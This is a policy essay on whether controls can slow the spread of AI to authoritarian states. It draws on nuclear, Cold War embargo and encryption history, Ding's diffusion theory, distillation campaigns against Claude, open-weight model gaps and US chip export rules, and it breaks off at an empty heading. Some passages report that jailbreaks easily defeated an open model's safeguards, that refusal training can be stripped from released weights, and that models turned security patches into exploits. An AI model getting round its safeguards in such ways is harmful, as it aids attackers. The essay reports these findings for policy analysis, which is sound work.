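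Barez and colleagues acknowledge that public agencies almost never switch such safeguards on by default, and that researchers have hardly measured how often anyone uses them. Privacy protection and interpretability also depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the system, which a legislature can require of a welfare office in Amsterdam but nobody can require of the police in Xinjiang.

Tools for the public avoid this problem because people can use them without the state's consent. But in the harshest regimes, using one can attract attention, as with the 51 internet tools on the Xinjiang police list. Encryption that a phone maker switches on for every customer is safer because no user stands out, but a government can still ban the phone.

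## What earlier technologies show about spread and control

In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a munition that companies could not export without a licence. The government dropped most of those limits within ten years, and most phones now include strong encryption as standard. Limits on nuclear weapons have held much better, for more than half a century. These two cases and the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc give some idea of when controls slow a technology's spread and whether that spread can be reversed, though none of them closely matches AI.

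### Nuclear weapons

In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The committee doubted that inspectors could police plants run by national governments. If the authority alone could lawfully run such plants, finding a national one would itself be a warning.

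The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June. It added punishments that no country could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union feared that this would preserve the American monopoly and demanded that the United States destroy its bombs first, and by the end of the year the plan had failed.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, although General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, had expected it to last up to twenty. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of an American design that its spies had obtained. The spying probably saved a year or two, but Soviet physicists were able enough to have built a bomb without it.

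Most countries never built nuclear weapons. In 1963, when four states had them, President Kennedy feared that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine, and the most recent, North Korea, first tested a weapon in 2006. The main obstacle is producing the enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide and equipment that few countries can supply.

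Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate disarmament.

Some nuclear technology also leaked through civilian supply. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. A Pakistani engineer, A. Q. Khan, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Controls only partly explain why so few states have nuclear weapons. Japan and West Germany could have built bombs but relied on American protection instead.

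South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six when President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme in 1989. Technicians took the bombs apart, the government joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and international inspectors later checked its account. But the country melted down and kept the enriched uranium, and its engineers still knew how to make a bomb. De Klerk also acted voluntarily. He saw less need for the bombs as the Cold War ended, and he was preparing to negotiate an end to white minority rule.

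Advanced chips are like enriched uranium in that few companies can make them, the factories are conspicuous, and a frontier model needs a great many of them. But a country with one bomb needs more uranium or plutonium to make a second, whereas anyone with a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing. Soviet spies stole the design of the bomb, but their government still had to build an industry to produce one. Someone who steals a model's weights has a finished model and needs only enough chips to run it.

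A supplier also loses little by refusing to sell bombs, because bombs have no civilian use. But banks, hospitals and schools use the same AI chips as armies, so refusing to sell the chips affects all of them.

### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is the nearest historical equivalent to today's chip controls. From about 1950 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan kept common lists of goods that members would not sell to communist countries without the others' consent. The lists covered weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and precision machine tools. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the rules through its own laws.

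A sale made before the embargo shows why its founders cared about individual components. In 1946 the British government let Rolls-Royce sell jet engines to the Soviet Union, which had good aircraft designers but no good jet engine. Once Soviet engineers had copied the engine, Britain could not take the knowledge back, and a few years later the engine powered the MiG-15 fighters that fought American pilots over Korea.

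The embargo's clearest effect was on computers. In the late 1960s the Soviet government chose to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had brought out a successor. Soviet industry went on copying Western computers and chips and stayed years behind.

Much Western technology still reached the Soviet Union despite the controls. In 1981 a KGB officer passed files to France that revealed a large Soviet organisation for collecting Western technology through theft and front companies. Between 1982 and 1984 a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba sold the Soviet Union machines for shaping submarine propellers, describing them in the export papers as a simpler type. A Norwegian company supplied the computer controls. American officials said the machines made Soviet submarines harder to hear, though the submarines had already been getting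 quieter.

It is hard to say how much of the Soviet lag the embargo caused. Factory managers who had to meet production quotas had little reason to stop work and install new equipment, whether Soviet or Western. Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, describes the early post-war Soviet Union as much better at inventing than at putting inventions to use. If he is right, Soviet industry would have trailed even with free access to Western machines, though probably by less.

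The embargo was also expensive. A panel of the American National Academy of Sciences estimated that national security export controls cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985. CoCom's members often disagreed about what to restrict, and its lists went out of date as ordinary products improved. The American limits that outlived CoCom also went out of date. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer as powerful enough to fall under the export rules for supercomputers.

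Chip controls, like the embargo, depend on a few allied countries that make equipment nobody else can. CoCom shows that such countries can cooperate for decades, and that one dishonest company can undo part of their work. However, the Soviet Union traded relatively little with the West, while China is central to world manufacturing, has a large chip industry and releases AI models that people download worldwide.

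The embargo also had to stop machines that weighed several tonnes, whereas people in heavily sanctioned countries can use AI over the internet. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of working-age people using generative AI grew by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia. This growth is in the use of consumer products, which does not enable a government to build a frontier model.

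### Encryption

The American government wanted foreigners to have encryption that its intelligence agencies could break, so it limited exports by the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. From 1992 companies could easily export software with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion possibilities. Americans could use 128-bit keys at home, which allow about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many.

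Other people could soon break 40-bit encryption too. In 1995 a researcher in France found a key in eight days using about 120 ordinary computers. In 1997 a student at Berkeley found one in three and a half hours.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad despite US export controls on strong encryption. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. The controls did not cover printed books, so supporters later published the source code of a newer version on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

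By 1999 researchers had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that export controls were losing them sales to foreign rivals without keeping strong encryption from anyone. Online shopping needed secure connections, and some judges had ruled that the Constitution protected source code as speech. In January 2000 the US government allowed exports of ordinary encryption products to almost every country.

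While they lasted, the limits slowed adoption by ordinary users more than adoption by the people the government most wanted to watch, as Commey's model of withheld AI would predict. Many people used whatever encryption came with their browser, and companies often shipped the weak version abroad, but a criminal or foreign spy who cared about secrecy could get PGP.

The limits were still making Americans less safe fifteen years after Washington dropped them. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still supported the old export-grade encryption, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using it.

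As with PGP, no authority can collect all the copies of a model's published weights. But one capable programmer could write an encryption program from a published description and run it on a home computer, and training a frontier model takes far more than that. A published model also falls behind newer ones, while a well-designed encryption method can stay secure for decades. The experience of the 1990s is therefore strong evidence against trying to recall a model after its release, but weaker evidence against restricting the chips that developers need to train the next one.

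### Ding's account of how technology changes national power

A state that obtains a technology does not become powerful at once. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding examines three periods to study how general-purpose technologies, which have uses across the whole economy, have helped some countries overtake others. He argues that the winner is the country that adopts such a technology most widely, a process he calls diffusion. A common competing explanation is that the winner is the country that invents the most and dominates the newest industries.

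Ding attributes Britain's rise between about 1780 and 1840 more to iron machinery than to cotton and steam, which historians often credit. The machinery spread through many trades because Britain had plenty of mechanics able to install and repair it. In the decades before 1914 Germany led in chemicals and much of science, but the United States pulled ahead economically by using machine tools throughout its industries and training large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the late twentieth century Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, though many people expected it to. Ding's explanation is that American businesses used computers more widely and had more people trained to work with them.

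These changes took decades. New York had a public power station in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and half by about 1920. Older factories drove all their machines by belts from one central engine. Replacing that engine with a large electric motor achieved little, and the big gains came after owners rebuilt their factories with a separate motor for each machine.

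Ding says in his newsletter, ChinAI, that the book confirmed these long timelines for more than ten general-purpose technologies. He also found that electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. He cites this record to dispute Anthropic's claim that a regime could field a new military AI capability within weeks.

Ding's theory of why nations rise rests on a small sample of three periods, and it is easier to say with hindsight which technology mattered most. There is stronger evidence that technologies are adopted slowly, which means that briefly delaying a country's access to chips achieves less. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) accordingly recommends that the United States prepare for a "diffusion marathon" instead of a sprint to be the first with artificial general intelligence.

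His evidence is less reassuring about repression because it concerns the productivity of whole economies, in which millions of businesses must change how they work. A police force is one organisation with one chain of command, and Chinese police forces took up facial recognition within a few years.

### China's weakness in adoption

Ding argues that people overrate China's technological power because they measure its inventions. China ranks much lower on how widely its businesses use new technology. It has large cloud computing companies, but Ding puts the share of its businesses that use cloud computing at half the American level in *ChinAI*. He finds obstacles to using AI as well, including regulation and a shortage of skills, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*.

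Recent figures for AI support him on the direction, but they disagree about the size of the gap.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's estimate of generative AI use, 2025 | 16.3% | 28.3% |
| User counts and surveys, late 2025 | 42.8% of the population | 54.6% of working-age adults |

The Wire China (2026) reports Microsoft's figure for China, and China Innovation Watch compares the higher counts. Microsoft adjusts usage data from its own software for each country's devices and internet access, a method that may miss people who use Chinese apps on their phones. The Chinese count could be too high if it includes people who encountered AI only as a feature of another app. That count more than doubled in a year, so China's weakness may not last. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan describes a national plan with ambitious adoption goals.

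China may also be stronger in industry than in office work. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) summarises a RAND study which found that Chinese AI developers are more concentrated in robotics, manufacturing, transport and energy, and American ones in software, health care, research and cybersecurity. Because this finding is about the companies that make AI, it doesn't show how many factories use it well.

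China's difficulties don't predict how other authoritarian states will fare. Microsoft estimates that 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in early 2026, the highest share in the world, compared with 41.8% in Qatar and 31.3% in the United States. The UAE and Qatar are small, rich monarchies that can adopt AI quickly without leading in its invention.

### When the technology helps to deploy itself

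AI can write the software that connects it to a company's records, train the staff and do some of the work itself, whereas electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them. If AI also helps to build better AI, both invention and adoption could be much faster than in Ding's cases.

Early adoption has been fast. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites payment records showing that 55.9% of the American businesses in one large sample paid for AI in September 2026, less than four years after the release of ChatGPT. Benaich warns that a payment does not show how much a company uses AI or whether it profits from doing so. The change in programming is deeper. Microsoft reports that the number of accepted code changes involving AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026.

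Ding accepts that recursive self-improvement could make AI different from earlier technologies, but argues that organisations would still have to adjust. He cites an OpenAI team that built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time, the three engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor work by the AI. Their main job became designing the conditions in which AI agents worked and checking the results. Ding expects such adjustments to take much longer across an economy or an army.

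A reader objects that the newsletter dismisses the chance of massive improvement in a short time. The objection has some force, because the Friday clean-ups were temporary and better models should need less supervision. A new company can also build around AI from the start and take customers from competitors that are slow to change.

But Ding's point holds where delays have causes other than a shortage of skill. Governments have to pass laws, soldiers have to trust a system before they rely on it, and new power stations and robots take time to build. Adoption will therefore probably be fastest in software and slowest in physical work that carries serious risks.

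### Selling chips and selling bombs

In January 2026, as the US government moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China, Amodei said of the sales in an interview at Davos, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports the remark, and eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) adds that he compared it to boasting that Boeing had made the casings. He was criticising one of Anthropic's investors, since Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in the company.

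AI chips are not literally comparable to nuclear weapons. A chip is an input with many peaceful uses, so it has more in common with a centrifuge than with a bomb. A few bombs can transform a small country's security at once, while the effect of a chip sale depends on how many chips the buyer gets and how many it already has. Chips also become obsolete within years, whereas a state can maintain a warhead for decades.

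China is also already close to the frontier. Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reports that the head of Google DeepMind said at the same meeting that Chinese technology was only months behind. A sale would therefore strengthen a capability China already has.

But the case for refusing the sale does not depend on the comparison. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei also put the United States "many years ahead of China" in making chips. If China is months behind in models and years behind in chips, then chips are what it lacks, and selling them would give up the larger lead. Britain's 1946 sale of jet engines to the Soviet Union is a better parallel, because the Soviets could already build the rest of the aircraft. That parallel still overstates the danger in one respect, because Soviet engineers could copy the engine, whereas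 a Chinese company that takes an H200 apart still lacks the machines to manufacture it in quantity.

AI could eventually matter more to a regime's survival than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons deter invaders, but the Soviet Union collapsed from within despite having tens of thousands of warheads. Advanced AI might help a ruler against threats from his own officials and people. Better chips would add little to the kind of rule-based policing used in Xinjiang, but they would matter more if a government tried to replace its officials and soldiers with AI.

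## How AI models spread, and whether spread can be undone

A government that wanted to replace its officials with AI would need a capable model as well as chips. Customs officers can stop chips at a border, but a model is only a set of files and the knowledge of how to make them. It can spread in five ways. The developer may publish the weights, a rival may distil the model, a thief may copy it, other researchers may repeat the work from published papers, or the cost of building an equally good model may fall until many more organisations can afford it.

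### Published weights

The best open-weight models are Chinese. In December 2026 the leader was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi. So even if American developers stopped publishing weights, countries like Iran and Belarus could still get good models. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026).

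Even a very large model fits on a portable drive. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that the previous version, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. If each takes up half a byte, as in heavily compressed models, the whole model fills 1.4 terabytes. Running it is harder, because the weights have to fit in the memory of AI chips. An Nvidia H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so one working copy needs at least ten of them. Any interior ministry can afford ten chips, but reading a whole country's messages would take many copies running at once. Limits on chips can therefore still matter after a model has spread.

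### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a laboratory sends it many prompts aimed at one skill, such as coding, and trains its own model on the answers. The laboratory can also ask the stronger model to write out its reasoning step by step, or to grade the weaker model's answers so that training rewards the good ones.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: more than 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers, who spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected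 nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In some of its requests, DeepSeek asked Claude for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer users away from such subjects, in which case an American model helped to build Chinese censorship.

Critics dispute how Anthropic presented this. Fortune (2026) asked where an attack ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models, so it objects to the false identities and broken terms of service, not the technique.

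Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, has questioned how much distillation matters to Chinese laboratories. Anthropic's figures partly support his doubt, since DeepSeek, the best known of the three, made only about 1% of the exchanges. But the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. DeepSeek taught much smaller models to reason using about 800,000 examples, mostly generated with its own R1 model. By comparison, 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could teach a model a narrow skill, but could hardly teach it the full range of a frontier model's abilities.

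Anthropic also argues that people are wrong to treat China's rapid progress as evidence that chip controls have failed, because much of that progress came from American models and distilling them on this scale itself requires advanced chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and outsiders cannot check how much of the progress came from Claude. If distillation works as well as Anthropic fears, it also complicates the case for controls, because a country short of chips can make up part of the difference by using American models through inexpensive accounts.

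Later tests offer some indirect evidence. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable, a newer Anthropic model. K3 did well on general tests, but NIST, the American standards agency, reports that it failed on all 41 attempts to write an exploit that takes over a target computer. The models best at hacking succeeded on 20 of the 41 on average. The Decoder suggests that K3 may have learned mostly from Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming, which would leave it weaker in other areas. That is plausible, but K3 may instead have had too little training in writing exploits, since its successor became far better at it after more training by Moonshot itself.

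### Theft, published research and falling cost

A thief who wants a model's weights might break into the developer's network or recruit an employee. A 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, identified 38 ways to attempt such a theft. Because weights can take up terabytes, they are harder to move unnoticed than a stolen password, and a developer can limit how fast data leaves its servers.

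In the best-known leak, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about two weeks one recipient had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them.

Published research spreads more slowly, because a reader still has to reproduce the results. Another laboratory tries the method described in a paper on a small model and, if it works, repeats it at full size with its own data and chips. Secrecy helps less than one might expect, because once a company shows that a model can do something, its rivals know that the problem has a solution and roughly where to look.

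Falling costs help even those who neither steal nor copy models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $12.5 million in two years, even if chips became no cheaper. Running models is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware reach a given level of frontier performance within a year.

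A restriction on chips may stop a state from training a frontier model this year, but the same stock of chips will later be enough to train an equally capable model. The restriction can therefore only keep the state behind the frontier.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 involved several of these routes at once. The Hangzhou laboratory had published an earlier model, V3, a month before. The research firm SemiAnalysis scores V3 at 94.1 on a composite of tests, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this type of model with o1-preview in September 2024 and kept its training method secret.

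DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model, so other laboratories could use the same method. R1 attempted mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and the training strengthened whatever reasoning led to correct answers. An Epoch AI analysis found that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. Within a week of the release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day, and commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment" for the United States.

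R1 showed that OpenAI had gained about four months by keeping a method secret, and that a Chinese laboratory could come close to the frontier while American chip controls were in force. DeepSeek still trained on thousands of Nvidia chips, so R1 did not show that compute had stopped mattering.

A year later, Just Security described the picture as considerably more complicated. OpenAI had told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. R1 may therefore have been cheap partly because it drew on work that American companies had paid for. But R1 was not a fluke, since Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind the frontier through nearly two more years of rapid progress.

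### How far open models trail

Raschka measures the gap by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a combined measure of general ability, to when the open model's weights came out. R1 was 130 days behind, the time since o1-preview came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap widens every day until someone publishes a better open model.

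In October 2026, Barry measured AI models' hacking ability for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model on his index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses practical tests of the same ability. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI had models attempt 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It repeated this with harder networks for *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

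| Estimate | Ability | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
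| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

Raschka's estimate of a three-month gap and Barry's of six to seven months differ partly because they concern different abilities. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when it came out, but it failed all 41 of NIST's exploit attempts. The dates also matter, because Barry published before the weights of K3.1 Pro were available. AISI's latest comparison, with a closed model from June 2026, suggests a somewhat smaller gap than his.

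The choice of test also affects the result, since developers can tune a model to public questions. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The general gap may therefore be wider than three months. All these estimates leave out models that laboratories in China and the United States have not released.

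How much advantage a gap of a few months gives depends on how fast the frontier moves. Mozilla estimates that the length of task the best closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the models behind them can, since 2 to the power of 4.4/5.5 is 1.74. If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 3. Recursive self-improvement could therefore leave the followers much weaker relative to the leaders by speeding up progress, even if the lag in months didn't grow.

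### What can no longer be undone

AISI points out that a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse and fix weak safeguards. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which anyone with the weights can often easily reverse.

Some models have weak safeguards even before anyone alters their weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of earlier open models. When one model refused a task, the testers could usually get it to comply by asking again.

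A published model loses value relative to newer ones. On Epoch AI's general index, the May 2025 version of R1 scores 142, about 5 points below OpenAI's o3, which came out the month before. By April 2026, the best OpenAI model was 17 points ahead of R1. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes open models as perpetually catching up, because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

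A model loses relative value as newer ones appear, but this protects rival states much better than it protects a regime's own subjects. Relative ability matters most in a contest with another advanced state. An old model is less useful for breaking into software that newer models have already helped to repair, and an army that relies on it may lose to one with something better. Surveillance depends less on having the best model, because private messages do not become harder to read each year. A model that can translate and summarise them and pick out the people organising a strike will still be able to do so when far better models exist.

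### Limits set before release

Even if nobody can withdraw a model once it is released, its developer can still choose what to train it on. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising as training continued. The company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later training. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding work.

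Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. Each had three attempts at writing a working exploit for recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate but left most of the ability in place. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Hacking draws on the same skills as programming, so it is difficult to remove one and keep the other. Someone with the weights could also retrain the model on security material, much of which is public.

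The company's stated aim was modest. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes it as not wanting open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This rule allows open models to become more dangerous as long as a closed model already has the same capability. It would do even less to prevent repression. A developer can at least try to remove exploits from the training data, but repression uses a model's ability to read, sort and summarise text, which every customer wants.

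A government can also act before release, as China proposed in October 2026. Its draft export controls cover 23 AI technologies. They would ban the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malware, and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process.

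The exemption fits the view that a state can control a technology only until someone publishes it. Beijing also has a commercial reason for it, because Chinese companies win users abroad by giving models away. AsiaOne reports that the draft would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or an app, which the supplier can still cut off. China, the main target of American controls, is preparing to control the spread of its own AI, so democracies are not the only states that want to limit spread.

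### Using the delay to adapt

If controls can only delay the spread of a capability, governments might do better to spend the delay preparing for it. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued this in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The first model with a dangerous ability is usually expensive and comes from a frontier company, and cheaper models follow. Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", during which people can strengthen the systems that the ability threatens.

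The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that governments can stop the spread of AI, and they warn that trying would concentrate it in a few companies whose failure or misuse would then endanger everyone. They would rather put defences where the harm occurs. For example, email providers can filter fraudulent messages whichever model wrote them.

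Software security is the best test so far. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3, released in August, similarly capable, so the defenders had about four months before anyone could download such a model. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, has since urged organisations to prepare. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets this as an admission that governments can no longer keep such abilities from malicious users.

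Four months is a short time, because after a flaw is found, the program's maker still has to write a repair and deliver it to every user. An attacker who reads the published repair can work out the flaw that it fixes. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this for six recent releases of the Firefox browser, using about $1,000 of compute for each. The model succeeded before the repairs reached users. Adaptation can therefore expose people to new attacks unless companies also deliver their repairs faster.

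In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his views after a wave of serious flaws became public in October 2026. He describes specialists under great strain as they repair the internet, and takes this as a sign that the system is working. That seems fair for countries where companies and governments want the repairs made, but it is too early to say whether the repairs can keep up.

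The argument is much weaker for people who live under an authoritarian regime. People at risk from hackers, or the companies that serve them, control the software that needs strengthening, but a Uyghur in Xinjiang has no control over the police database that lists her. She gains a little when Apple or Google fixes a flaw in her phone, though the police can still search it at a checkpoint.

Controls on the spread of AI do not help people living under an authoritarian government much once a good enough model is available for download. They can do more to delay abilities that no open model has yet, such as the ability to replace officials altogether. A longer delay might give people inside the country time to organise or leave, but the government can use the same months to merge its databases so that a model is useful on the day it arrives.

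## Export controls on AI chips and their record

Governments can control AI chips more easily than AI models because very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for frontier AI, and a few other companies, such as AMD and Google, design most of the rest. Almost all of these designers rely on one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC prints the very fine circuits on its most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells.

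American export law covers many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so a chip can need an American licence even if it goes directly from Taiwan to China. ASML also needs permission from the Dutch government, which has never let it ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China.

### How the rules measure a chip

Since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), American rules have graded chips by total processing performance (TPP). The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. Its formula is:

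TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip can do per second. Each step counts as two operations because it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with.

Nvidia's H200 can do about 989.5 trillion of these steps a second with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. Nvidia advertises twice that speed by assuming the chip can skip half the calculations, but the rules exclude this shortcut.

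Exporting a data-centre chip to China requires a licence if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. Because a buyer could link many smaller chips, the rules also limit performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 needs a licence if its density is 1.6 or more, and one with a TPP of at least 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 3.2 or more. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to fall just below these limits, with a TPP of 2,368 and an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9.

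### From the first controls to the H200

The October 2022 rule covered powerful chips only if they could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections on its H100 and sold the result in China as the H800, with the same total processing performance (TPP). DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The October 2023 rule dropped the connection-speed condition, which stopped sales of the H800. Nvidia then offered the H20, which has only 15% of the H100's TPP but a lot of fast memory, so it is better at running models than at training them.

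In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have extended licensing of AI chip exports to the whole world. Eighteen allies and partners could have bought chips almost freely, while most other countries would each have been limited to 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not weights that anyone could download.

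Industry and allied governments objected to the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The administration also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American law.

The ban on the H20 was similarly short. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the chip, which stopped sales. In July the administration reversed its decision, and in August it agreed to issue licences in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20 and asking whether the chip contained a hidden way to track or disable it.

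In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200. The next month the bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse a licence and began deciding case by case, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The change applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000, which includes the H200 but not Nvidia's newer B200, whose TPP is about 36,000.

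Under the conditions published in the Federal Register (2026), an exporter may ship to China and Macau at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States. It must show that the sales will not take factory capacity away from American orders, and the buyer must prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. China was again reluctant, and Reuters reported in January 2026 that customs officers had told Chinese agents not to bring H200s into the country.

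| Period | Strongest Nvidia AI chip China could legally import | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | A100 | 4,992 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 15,832 |
| Early 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | 2,368 |
| April to July 2025 | None comparable | – |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | H20, with a licence | 2,368 |
| Since January 2026 | H200, with a licence | 15,832 |

In the first year of the controls, Chinese companies could buy more powerful chips than before, because Nvidia had released a new generation.

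### The remote-access rule of November 2026

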